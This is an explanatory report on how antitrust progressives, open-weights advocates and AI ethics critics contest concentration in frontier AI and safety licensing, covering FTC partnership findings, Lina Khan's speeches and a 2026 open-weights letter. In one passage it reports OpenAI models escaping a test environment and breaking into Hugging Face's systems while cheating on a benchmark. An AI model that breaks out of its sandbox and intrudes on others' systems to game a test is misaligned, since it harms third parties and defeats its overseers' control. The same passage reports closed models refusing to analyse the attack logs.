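# Antitrust, open weights and AI ethics: the shared case against concentration in frontier AI, and its answer to safety rules

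## The three groups, the market they object to, and the safety proposals at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, of which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best known. Three groups with different politics object to so few companies building these models: progressives who want stronger antitrust law, advocates of models that anyone can download and run, and scholars of AI ethics. Members of all three also suspect that AI safety rules, especially those that large companies support, will keep smaller rivals out. Their opponents consider advanced AI dangerous enough to justify strict rules even if few developers can meet them. The critics share arguments more often than they share organisations, and they do not all favour the same policies.

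### Who objects

Antitrust progressives are the regulators, scholars and campaigners who treat concentrated private power as a harm in itself, regardless of its effect on prices. They are called neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, the US Supreme Court justice who wrote against corporate bigness in the early twentieth century. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, is the best known of them, and the Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project campaign for their ideas in Washington. Before AI, they worried about the large internet platforms, and Khan became known in 2017 for a law-review article on Amazon.

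Open-weights advocates oppose restrictions on publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during its training. They include developers such as Meta and the French company Mistral, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, and free-market think tanks. Their older fear was that the state or the owner of a dominant product would control software. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption programs, and programmers fought the restriction in court as a limit on speech. Most of these advocates accept some regulation. The libertarian group TechFreedom, for instance, argued in *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024) that the FTC's existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices would work better than new licences. Some very large firms are also advocates. AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* (2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the two dozen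 signers of a July 2026 letter defending open weights, so a company can oppose limits on weights without objecting to concentration.

AI ethics critics study what AI does to people now and who profits from it. They include Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a policy research group; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League; and Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Before chatbots, these critics worried about software that sorted job applicants, welfare claimants or faces, and erred most often on people with little power to object. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found that the programs misjudged darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* urges campaigners to treat AI as a fight about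 power.

### The AI stack

The industry describes its supply chain as a stack, in which each layer depends on the ones below. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), describes the stack in detail. The bottom layer is chips, where a few firms dominate important parts of production. Nvidia designs the processors behind ChatGPT, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The next layer is cloud computing, the servers and networks on which AI runs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate it.

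Data and models come next. Companies collect and clean data, then train models on it, which is expensive. Other businesses either download a finished model from a hub, a site that hosts models, and alter it as they like, or send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). With an API, the developer keeps the model and sets the terms. A model that outsiders can use only through its developer's service is a closed model. Applications, such as ChatGPT, are at the top. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in Microsoft's cloud, on Nvidia's chips.

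Counting the firms that sell AI applications therefore makes the market look more competitive than it is. New applications seemed to appear every day in 2024, but Narechania and Sitaraman point out that they all rested on technology from an oligopoly. Some firms also own several layers of the stack. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out servers, trains models and sells applications. AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain* reports that Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, noted at a Washington event in November 2023 that big technology companies owned or controlled most of the necessary resources, from semiconductors to the user interface.

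### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

Few firms build frontier models, partly because training a model costs a great deal and copying it costs very little. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, compared models with books and television shows in this respect in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report on open weights. OpenAI spent about $100 million training GPT-4. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would cost $7 billion at a conservative $20,000 each, while leading universities had hundreds. A company with many customers can spread such spending across all of them and put the proceeds into a better model, which a company with few customers cannot do.

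Economists call this a fixed cost, one that stays the same however much the firm sells. Rules can also create fixed costs. Suppose that every developer must buy a $5 million safety audit. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25 per cent. The rule would burden the start-up more even if lobbyists had no influence on it.

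Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which the firms subject to a rule shape it to serve themselves. They may make it burdensome enough to shut out rivals, or so weak that it changes nothing while the public believes the firms are being regulated. People who attack AI safety rules often allege both capture and a burden on small firms, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, since either can occur alone.

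### Open weights and open-source software

A large model has billions of weights. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on suitable hardware and train it further for a new purpose. A model is open-weights if its developer lets others do this, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

People often call such models "open source", but the comparison with software is loose. Open-source software comes as source code, which a programmer can read, correct and rebuild on an ordinary computer at almost no cost. Weights are long tables of numbers that nobody reads as a programmer reads code. To rebuild the model, an outsider would need the data, the training code and the computing budget. The FTC says "open-weights" because the software definition does not translate neatly to AI, as Khan (2024) explained in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*. A developer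 can also attach licence terms that limit what others do with the weights. NTIA therefore treats published weights as one component in a gradient of openness.

Model weights are files, so a developer cannot recall them once they are out. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, as two senators complained in a letter to the company (U.S. Senate, 2023). The developer of a closed model can change it after discovering a misuse, but Meta could not change the copies of LLaMA already in circulation.

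### Five kinds of safety proposal

The disputes in this field concern five kinds of proposal, which legislators often combine.

- Licensing: a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. Registration is the milder of the two, since the developer files information and needs nobody's consent.
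- Threshold rules: a duty applies only to models or companies above a set size. Four senators proposed safeguards for only the very largest models in U.S. Senate's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. A bill of September 2025 from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal joined a threshold to a form of licensing. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers who used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training would have to go through a federal evaluation programme, and would owe $1 million for each day they operated a model without clearance.
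- Limits on releasing weights: a government forbids publication, sets conditions on it, or controls exports. Twenty-three organisations warned the US Commerce Secretary against broad export controls in a letter of March 2024, Open Source Initiative's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). They accepted that openness sometimes makes risks worse, and asked officials to measure the added risk against what closed models and older tools already allow.
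- Agreements among developers to slow down: competitors hold back together, so that none loses ground by being careful. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked all AI laboratories to stop training state-of-the-art systems for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.
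- International limits on frontier development: states bind developers everywhere. Altman's testimony raised the possibility of licensing on a global scale. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. A ban of that kind would need many governments behind it to hold.

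### How the overlap appeared in 2023

The argument over safety rules and market power reached the US Senate on 16 May 2023, when Altman testified before a Judiciary subcommittee. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence, along with safety tests before deployment and independent audits. Altman said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to set, but one based on capability would be more accurate, and a model that could help create new biological agents would need a licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, also wanted licensing, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

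The objection came up at the same hearing. Senator Cory Booker called corporate concentration in technology "really terrifying" and asked Altman about it. Altman expected relatively few companies at the frontier and saw some benefit in that, because there would be fewer to watch. Altman also warned that regulation could impose burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle and a smaller one could not. Marcus raised the risk of regulatory capture, and Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, observed that rules can help the big companies get bigger. Critics have since presented licensing as a scheme to protect the leading firms, although Altman, its best-known sponsor, had publicly described that risk to the committee and asked for lighter treatment of start-ups and open-source projects.

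Three weeks later, U.S. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley sent Meta a letter about LLaMA. They granted that open-source AI could help prevent "a few select corporations" from dominating the field, but concluded that, for now, companies could control centralised models better. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. He argued that officials find open source hard to control and that some makers of closed products would like it gone. On 8 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), the two senators announced a framework for AI law. The framework calls for an independent body to license developers of models like GPT-4, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to limit regulatory capture.

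Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, responded to this line of thinking at the end of October. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, and the British government was about to host an AI Safety Summit. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called these events an important moment in the debate. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* conceded that bad actors can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. It called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition.

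Mozilla lists 82 of the 1,821 signatures beneath the text. The open-weights side is well represented, with Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, three people from Mistral, two from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, two from the research group EleutherAI, and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz. Well-known ethics critics also signed, including Kak, Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane. Although the text includes an argument about concentrated power, none of the 82 gives an antitrust campaign group as an affiliation. The ethics critics did not endorse unrestricted release by signing, since the signers said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI.

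No organisation has since united the three groups. They have worked together mostly in pairs, often with Mozilla as a partner. Mozilla commissioned the Open Markets Institute's report on AI competition, as Mozilla's *Unlocking AI research* discloses, and the two jointly published it as *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*. In July 2025 more than 90 groups launched the People's AI Action Plan against the Trump administration's AI policy. Its member list, from the AI Now Institute, includes antitrust and ethics groups but no model developer, investor or libertarian think tank.

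| Date | Joint effort | Antitrust progressives | Open-weights advocates | AI ethics critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness | None among the 82 names shown | Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Kak, Buolamwini, Raji, Birhane |
| November 2023 | Washington event on AI and market concentration | Open Markets Institute (host) | Not among the hosts | AI Now Institute (host) |
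| March 2024 | Letter to the Commerce Secretary | No dedicated antitrust group | Mozilla, EleutherAI, R Street Institute | Data & Society |
| October 2024 | Report on competition policy for AI | Open Markets Institute | Mozilla | Not a publisher |
| July 2025 | People's AI Action Plan | Open Markets Institute, American Economic Liberties Project | No developers, investors or libertarians | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Distributed AI Research Institute |

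Some civil-society groups move between these coalitions. Accountable Tech, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society, Fight for the Future and Public Knowledge signed the 2024 letter in favour of openness and joined the 2025 plan. Others cross over to the safety campaigners. AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists Courtney Radsch, a director at the Open Markets Institute, alongside the heads of PauseAI US and ControlAI, which both want to restrain frontier development. Mozilla is hard to place. In June 2026 its president, Mark Surman, wrote in *Mozilla President* (2026) of an open-source "rebel alliance" that could break Big Tech's grip on AI. Less than a month later, Mozilla joined Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the letter defending open weights.

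## The antitrust progressives' case: private power must be checked by law

Antitrust progressives begin with what a company needs to build an AI model: chips, cloud computing, data and skilled engineers. A few large firms control much of the supply and also sell AI products, so a start-up buys from its competitors. These firms can charge it more, serve it last, copy its product or buy it outright. In April 2023, Khan told reporters that a handful of firms already controlled "the necessary raw materials" of AI, and that incumbents might be tempted to "crush, absorb or otherwise unlawfully restrain" newcomers (Fortune, 2023).

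This complaint can hold even if prices don't rise. A chatbot may be free while a cloud company decides which of the chatbot's rivals will get chips this year. Neo-Brandeisians see that decision as a form of government by people nobody elected. Khan described the effect by drawing on the experience of founders she had met: "if one of the giants wants you to succeed, you just might."

### What Khan told the start-ups

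That line comes from Khan's speech on 25 July 2024 at Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and coaches start-ups. She began by saying that when a technology changes quickly, newcomers have their best chance of overtaking the leaders, but the leaders also have the most to lose and the strongest reason to abuse their position. Open-source software had helped newcomers through earlier changes of this kind, she said, and she gave the example of Linux, the free operating system that now runs the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN. She added that some of Y Combinator's own successes might never have existed without such software.

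She then turned to AI, where the cost of training had given the biggest technology companies a head start. With open weights, a start-up can download a model that somebody else has paid to train and spend its own money on a product. Investors can likewise fund new uses of models without first paying to build one.

Khan also argued that open weights could make start-ups less dependent on their suppliers, freeing them from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". If a company builds a legal research tool on a closed model, the model's owner can raise the price of API access once the tool has customers, and the company must pay or rebuild. If the company holds the weights, no one can change the terms on the copy it already has. The argument is stronger against closed developers than against cloud providers. A company with its own copy can move from one cloud to another,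 which gives it some bargaining power, but it still has to rent chips unless it can afford to buy them.

Khan added three warnings. First, some firms use openness to attract developers and grow quickly, then close off access once people depend on them. She pointed to the FTC's claim that Meta had let outside developers build apps that worked with Facebook, then cut off those that challenged it. Second, a developer can publish weights under a licence that bars anyone from using them to compete with it. Khan named no model, but Meta's licence for Llama 2 had forbidden people to use the model's outputs to improve rival language models. Third, criminals were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of people, including children, without their consent, and they could use open models for this too.

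Khan called openness "just one way" to help start-ups, and spent the rest of the speech on others. The FTC had banned most non-compete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival, because founders complained that the clauses kept them from hiring engineers at large firms. (A federal judge set the ban aside the month after her speech, before it took effect.) The agency had sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors rely on. It had also warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms of service to collect more data. Many investors in the room might have liked this enforcement less than her support for open weights.

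### The staff post and its removal

Staff in the FTC's Office of Technology had made a similar argument two weeks earlier, in a post of 10 July 2024 called "On Open-Weights Foundation Models". They wrote that open-weights models could drive competition, widen consumer choice and reduce costs. Some of these models run on a person's own device, which can improve privacy. The staff also discussed the risks. Andy Jung, a free-market lawyer at TechFreedom, quoted the post at an FTC meeting soon afterwards and said that it "correctly notes" the benefits. That summer, he agreed about the benefits of open weights with the staff of FTC chair Lina Khan, a prominent antitrust progressive.

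The post disappeared from the FTC's website in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which drew on a report by Wired. The agency had removed two posts on AI's harms to consumers in August, and in March it had deleted more than 300 others, most of them from Khan's years. Common Dreams noted that the administration gave no explanation. The agency may have been clearing out Khan's publications without much regard to their content, rather than rejecting her view of open weights. Gizmodo pointed out that President Trump's AI Action Plan, published that summer, encouraged companies to release open models and used the term "open-weight".

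The episode does show that the favourable view had little standing as official policy. Staff of one office had signed the post, and staff posts do not bind the commissioners. In January 2025 all five commissioners voted to let staff publish a longer report that cited the post, but the cover of that report also attributes the views to its authors alone. The view did have support beyond Khan and her staff. NTIA (2024), which came from a different department, recommended openness five days after her speech, along with active monitoring of the risks. But the FTC had not adopted the view in a form that a new chair would have to argue against, so somebody could simply take the page down.

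### What the FTC found in the partnerships

The FTC's longer report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), rests on better evidence than a speech or a post. In January 2024 the FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The FTC found that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. In return they received shares in the developers or rights to revenue and, to varying degrees, a right to be consulted.

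Much of the money came back to the investors. Anthropic, for example, promised in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, so part of Amazon's investment returned to it as cloud revenue. The arrangement also limited the investor's risk. One cloud company noted in internal documents that if its partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

Several of the terms bear directly on who may compete:

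- At least one agreement prevented the developer from launching a new model through its own service before the model was on its partner's cloud.
- At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and revenue, while it built AI products of its own.
- At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, a technique called distillation.
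- Leaving is slow. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and its published code suggests that engineers were still at work on the move 17 months later.

The passage about chips comes closest to Khan's complaint, because in it the companies themselves described newcomers going without while big customers were served. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing power but could not sign long contracts. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce processors. But a shortage would produce much the same result even if no supplier meant to harm start-ups. The staff also could not tell whether supply had improved since.

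The staff had studied three deals and had not questioned rivals or customers, so they declined to judge the effect on competition. They accused nobody of breaking the law and instead listed "areas to watch": access to chips and talent, the cost of switching clouds, and the flow of sensitive information. Khan was less guarded in the FTC's press release, saying the report showed how partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose secrets. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* found nothing disturbing in the report.

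Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner whom Trump made chair of the agency three days later, voted to publish but objected to the areas to watch. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called them speculation from a quick, narrow study and advised readers to skip them. He warned against rushing to regulate AI, but he also wanted the FTC to ensure that "Big Tech incumbents do not control AI innovators". He therefore disagreed with Khan more about evidence and timing than about whether the danger existed.

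The documents establish dependence, and they show that cloud companies had the means to favour their partners and, as investors, a reason to do so. But they do not show that a cloud company refused chips to a start-up to protect its partner, which is the conduct an antitrust court would look for.

### Is it too early to act?

*A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) examines that gap. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares the regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He thinks regulators rely on a theory of "monopoly leverage", in which a firm uses its hold on one market to take over another. He writes that antitrust scholars accept that theory only in particular circumstances, and usually regard combining two products as harmless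 or as a saving.

He sees the partnerships as a sensible division of labour. Developers know how to build models but lack money and data centres, and the cloud companies have both. A start-up that can get billions of dollars' worth of computing from Amazon does not need to build its own cloud first, which lowers the barrier to entry. Most developers also work with more than one platform. Anthropic, for example, took money from both Amazon and Google. OpenAI was an exception until 2025, when Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

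Barnett adds examples of technology companies that lost their lead. Cisco was the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android arrived. The share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. If leading digital companies lose their position like this, a regulator who acts early may be trying to prevent a monopoly that would never have formed, and may deter investors from financing the next challenger.

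The history is accurate, but it supports his case less than it seems to. Apple and Google, which displaced Nokia and BlackBerry, were already large, and their two operating systems have shared the smartphone market ever since. A market can change leaders and still be controlled by a few companies, which is what worries the progressives.

Two years before Barnett's article came out, Narechania and Sitaraman had replied to the general argument for waiting. They accept that AI models change quickly but argue that the supply chain beneath them does not. When they wrote, Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI processors, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sold the machines needed to make the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each. Better AI models would not change either company's position. Delay also gives the leading firms time to build up political influence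 as well as market share, so that rules are weak or never come.

Both sides can cite the FTC's suit against Meta. The agency sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled against it because it had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly now that people also spent time on TikTok and YouTube. The case can support Barnett's argument as an example of competitors catching up with a dominant firm. It can also support Narechania and Sitaraman's, because it took five years to reach a judgment on deals that were already old when it began.

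They share some of Barnett's doubts about using antitrust suits in AI, but for nearly the opposite reason. He fears that enforcers will act before there is any harm, while they expect enforcers to act only afterward, one case at a time, in courts that have been narrowing antitrust doctrine for forty years. They and Barnett disagree about whether a market's structure is enough to justify rules or a government must first find someone misusing it. The structural evidence is strong for chips and cloud computing, and rules that only require equal treatment would do little damage if the fear of misuse proved mistaken. Breaking up a company on the same evidence would be much riskier.

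### Rules borrowed from railways and telephones

Narechania and Sitaraman look for such rules in what they call the law of networks, platforms and utilities. American governments developed it for railways, telephones, electricity and other businesses where one or a few suppliers tend to dominate. Its rules apply in advance to everyone in the industry, so no one has to prove in court that a particular firm meant to harm a particular rival.

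A non-discrimination rule would make a cloud company offer its services to competitors on the terms it gives its own model-builders and partners. That would have mattered to the start-ups in the FTC's documents that could not get processors. Open-access rules would require the owner of a scarce service to sell it to qualified buyers, and rate regulation would limit the price. Interoperability rules would make it easier to switch suppliers. A developer whose software works only with Nvidia's chips must rewrite part of it to use another maker's, and a common standard would reduce that work.

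They also want the government to consider competition when it spends money, for instance when it subsidises chip factories or buys software. They suggest customer-owned cooperatives, publicly owned AI services and the forced separation of businesses in different layers. The three groups of critics disagree about the last two remedies.

They argue that rules of this kind would increase innovation, contrary to the usual complaint that regulation slows it. Equal access to lower layers such as the cloud protects the people who build applications on them. If Google can favour its own applications over those of the companies that rent its cloud, fewer people will bother to build rivals.

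They extend the argument to bias and privacy, the older concerns of the AI ethics critics. If hundreds of applications run on one model, a bias in the model can appear in all of them, so regulating the model's developer might work better than regulating each application. More competition could also give buyers less biased or more private products. That benefit is doubtful when the buyer is not the person at risk. For example, an employer chooses the program that screens job applicants, and the applicants whom the program wrongly rejects have no say in the purchase.

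Narechania and Sitaraman expect less of open weights than Khan did. A free model still runs on Nvidia's chips and usually in one of three companies' clouds, and large platforms have used open-source systems to entrench themselves before. The two call open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition. Khan gave similar warnings but offered her audience of founders more hope.

### Khan in 2026: existing law and new law

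Antitrust progressives support regulation, although they object to safety rules that the large companies favour. Khan spent the autumn of 2026 asking for more regulation. In September, Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reported her call to enforce existing laws against AI companies. She discussed the same idea on public radio at the start of October (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026). She had argued in a press article that plenty of existing laws could check the AI giants and that officials should use them.

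On 4 October Khan went further, dismissing on television a voluntary accord that the heads of the leading companies had just signed at the White House. The president had called it "morally" binding. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her as saying that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure". She recalled that a decade earlier social media companies had also suggested that old laws did not fit their new products, and had offered to police themselves. She wanted investigators to find out what the AI companies had known about their systems' dangerous behaviour. She had little faith in the FTC's own inquiry because the agency's chair had said that the president makes its decisions.

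She then asked Congress to legislate. She said the United States had a long history of governing technologies that were both transformative and dangerous, naming railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Her request is consistent with her appeal to existing law, because fraud and product liability rules apply after harm has happened, while a new statute could set conditions before a product reaches anyone.

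Others in the movement put more weight on existing laws. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why anyone should panic when Congress and the agencies could just use the laws already in place. They describe the leading laboratories' plans to coordinate on safety as "cartelization". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

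Khan's three precedents lead to quite different laws. Congress began to regulate railroads in 1887 by requiring reasonable rates and forbidding them to favour one shipper over another. Narechania and Sitaraman's rules on equal access follow that model, which is aimed at private power. A drug company, by contrast, must persuade the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and a utility needs a federal licence to build and run a reactor. In the remarks that ABC News reported, Khan did not say whether an AI developer should also need permission. If she meant the comparison literally, her position would be close to what Gary Marcus and Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

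She would also have to reconcile it with her speech at Y Combinator. A reactor has one operator, which the government can inspect and strip of its licence, whereas a published model may have thousands of users and can't be withdrawn. A licensing law could let a developer publish weights after a safety review, but the review would have to consider everything that strangers might later do with the model. The review would also be a fixed cost, which would burden start-ups most.

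Licensing can take market power into account, however. From 1970 to 2005, a utility that applied to build a commercial reactor in the United States had to undergo an antitrust review as well as a safety review. In several cases, regulators granted the licence on condition that the utility share the plant's power, or its transmission lines, with smaller utilities nearby. A licence for frontier AI could carry a similar condition, such as a duty to sell computing time to smaller developers on equal terms.

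## The open-weights advocates' case: anyone should be able to build and run AI

A licence that obliged a developer to share its computing power would still leave officials deciding who may build a frontier model. Open-weights advocates don't want anyone, whether an official or a dominant company, to make that decision. They hold this position for different reasons, and only some of them would welcome the rules that Narechania and Sitaraman propose.

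### Programmers, libertarians, start-ups and investors

Free-software programmers have argued since the 1980s that people should be free to use, study, modify and share the programs they depend on. The security researcher Niels Provos applied the idea to AI in a June 2026 essay, which Noqta summarised. He argued that an open model runs on the user's own machines, that the user can keep one exact version for as long as it works, and that no government can revoke it.

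However, software is cheaper to give away than AI. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that open-source projects depend on donated labour, while training a model also takes hardware and electricity that somebody has to buy. Volunteers can improve a published model, but a company or government usually has to pay to train it first.

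Libertarians object to needing the state's permission to build or run AI. Their best argument is that a swindler who clones a voice breaks the law whatever software he uses, so officials should pursue him. Jung, speaking for TechFreedom in August 2024, told the FTC that it already had the powers it needed. It can act against deception, and against practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. In an unfairness case it must also weigh the injury against any benefit to consumers or competition, so cheaper products and new rivals would count in an open model's favour.

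Jung preferred this to SB 1047, a California bill that he said would create an agency to license open models. He overstated the bill, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and certify that they followed them, but not to wait for approval. The governor vetoed it. Jung also did not address how existing law would reach offenders abroad. The FTC can act before anyone is harmed, but it would struggle to sue a criminal gang in another country that uses a downloaded model.

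Start-ups care most about cost and their suppliers' power. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, took their case to Washington in the spring of 2024. In *Why YC went to DC* (Tan, 2024), he asked for support for open models because closed ones can concentrate power, and judged that safety fears about open models had "so far proven to be overblown". He also asked for "forceful remedies" against the largest firms. He wanted the government to require these firms to make their products work with competitors' products, stop them from favouring their own services, and ban non-compete clauses. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, made much the same case to Y Combinator founders the following month. A libertarian who distrusts the FTC's ambitions could support open models and still reject Tan's other requests.

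Investors have developed the most detailed policy. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, set out the view of Andreessen Horowitz, where both work. They warn of "bans in disguise", rules that developers of open models cannot obey. For example, a law might require developers to withdraw a customer's licence after misuse, but open-source licences are irrevocable. They want officials to punish harmful uses and not regulate development. They also argue that American restrictions would not eliminate open models, because 80 per cent of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones.

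Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both publish weights, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. But financial interest does not always predict an investor's opinion. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, criticised the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting and said "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. Lonsdale also co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that supports open weights, so he has financial interests on both sides.

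### The letter of 24 July 2026

These arguments came together in the summer of 2026, when the US government was considering how to respond to Chinese open models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, was about to publish the weights of a strong new model, Kimi K3. On 22 July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Some officials were reportedly thinking of banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

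Two days later, a coalition that Fortune (2026) described as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter to policymakers. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signers. PPC Land reported 77 by 27 July, and a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of 3 August. A writer at CNAS (2026), a security think tank, noticed that the letter never mentions China.

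The signers argue that open weights increase competition among model developers and also in chips, cloud computing, applications and services. This is most convincing for applications and hosting. Many companies can build products on the same free model, and cloud providers can compete on price to run it. With a closed model, the owner decides who may do either. The argument is weakest for chips, which a free model still needs. The signers also ask the government to expand start-ups' access to computing power, which suggests that free weights alone are not enough.

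They also say that open weights give customers control. A business can keep its data on its own servers, adapt the model and avoid being locked into one provider. A recent shutdown had shown the risk of depending on a provider. On 12 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no practical way to check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide for nearly three weeks. A company running its own copy of an open model would have been able to keep using it.

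That control covers only the version a customer already has. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A business that wants a newer model may therefore have to accept different terms.

The signers also warn that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure". Intruders can breach them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The June shutdown supports the warning, although its cause was political. But an open model can spread a failure too. The House committees describe how a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. If the original had a hidden flaw, all the models derived from it may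 have the same flaw, and the developer can't repair them remotely. Having many different models, rather than many copies of one, reduces this danger.

The advocates argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so the people protecting computer systems need models of similar ability. Earlier that month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Closed frontier models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to go through more than 17,000 actions.

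Platformer reported that the Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. This caused the refusal, but advocates tend to leave it out when they tell the story. Anthropic already gives selected organisations early access to its cyber models. A wider scheme of that kind could help victims without publishing any weights, but only those the company had approved in time.

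### Why the largest firms signed

Amazon, Google and OpenAI were not original signers but had joined by August. The longer list also includes Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Y Combinator. No antitrust campaign group signed, and neither did the AI Now Institute or TechFreedom. The table groups some of the signers by their main business and gives the most obvious way each group could gain.

| Main business | Among the first 25 | Joined later | Likely gain from free models |
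|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | AMD, Intel | More buyers of processors |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | More customers renting servers |
| Closed models | None | OpenAI | Little, beyond freedom to publish models of its own |
| Sharing or hosting models | Hugging Face | Together AI, Fireworks AI | More models to host and more users |
| Applications | Perplexity, Replit | Notion, Spotify | Lower bills and easier switching |
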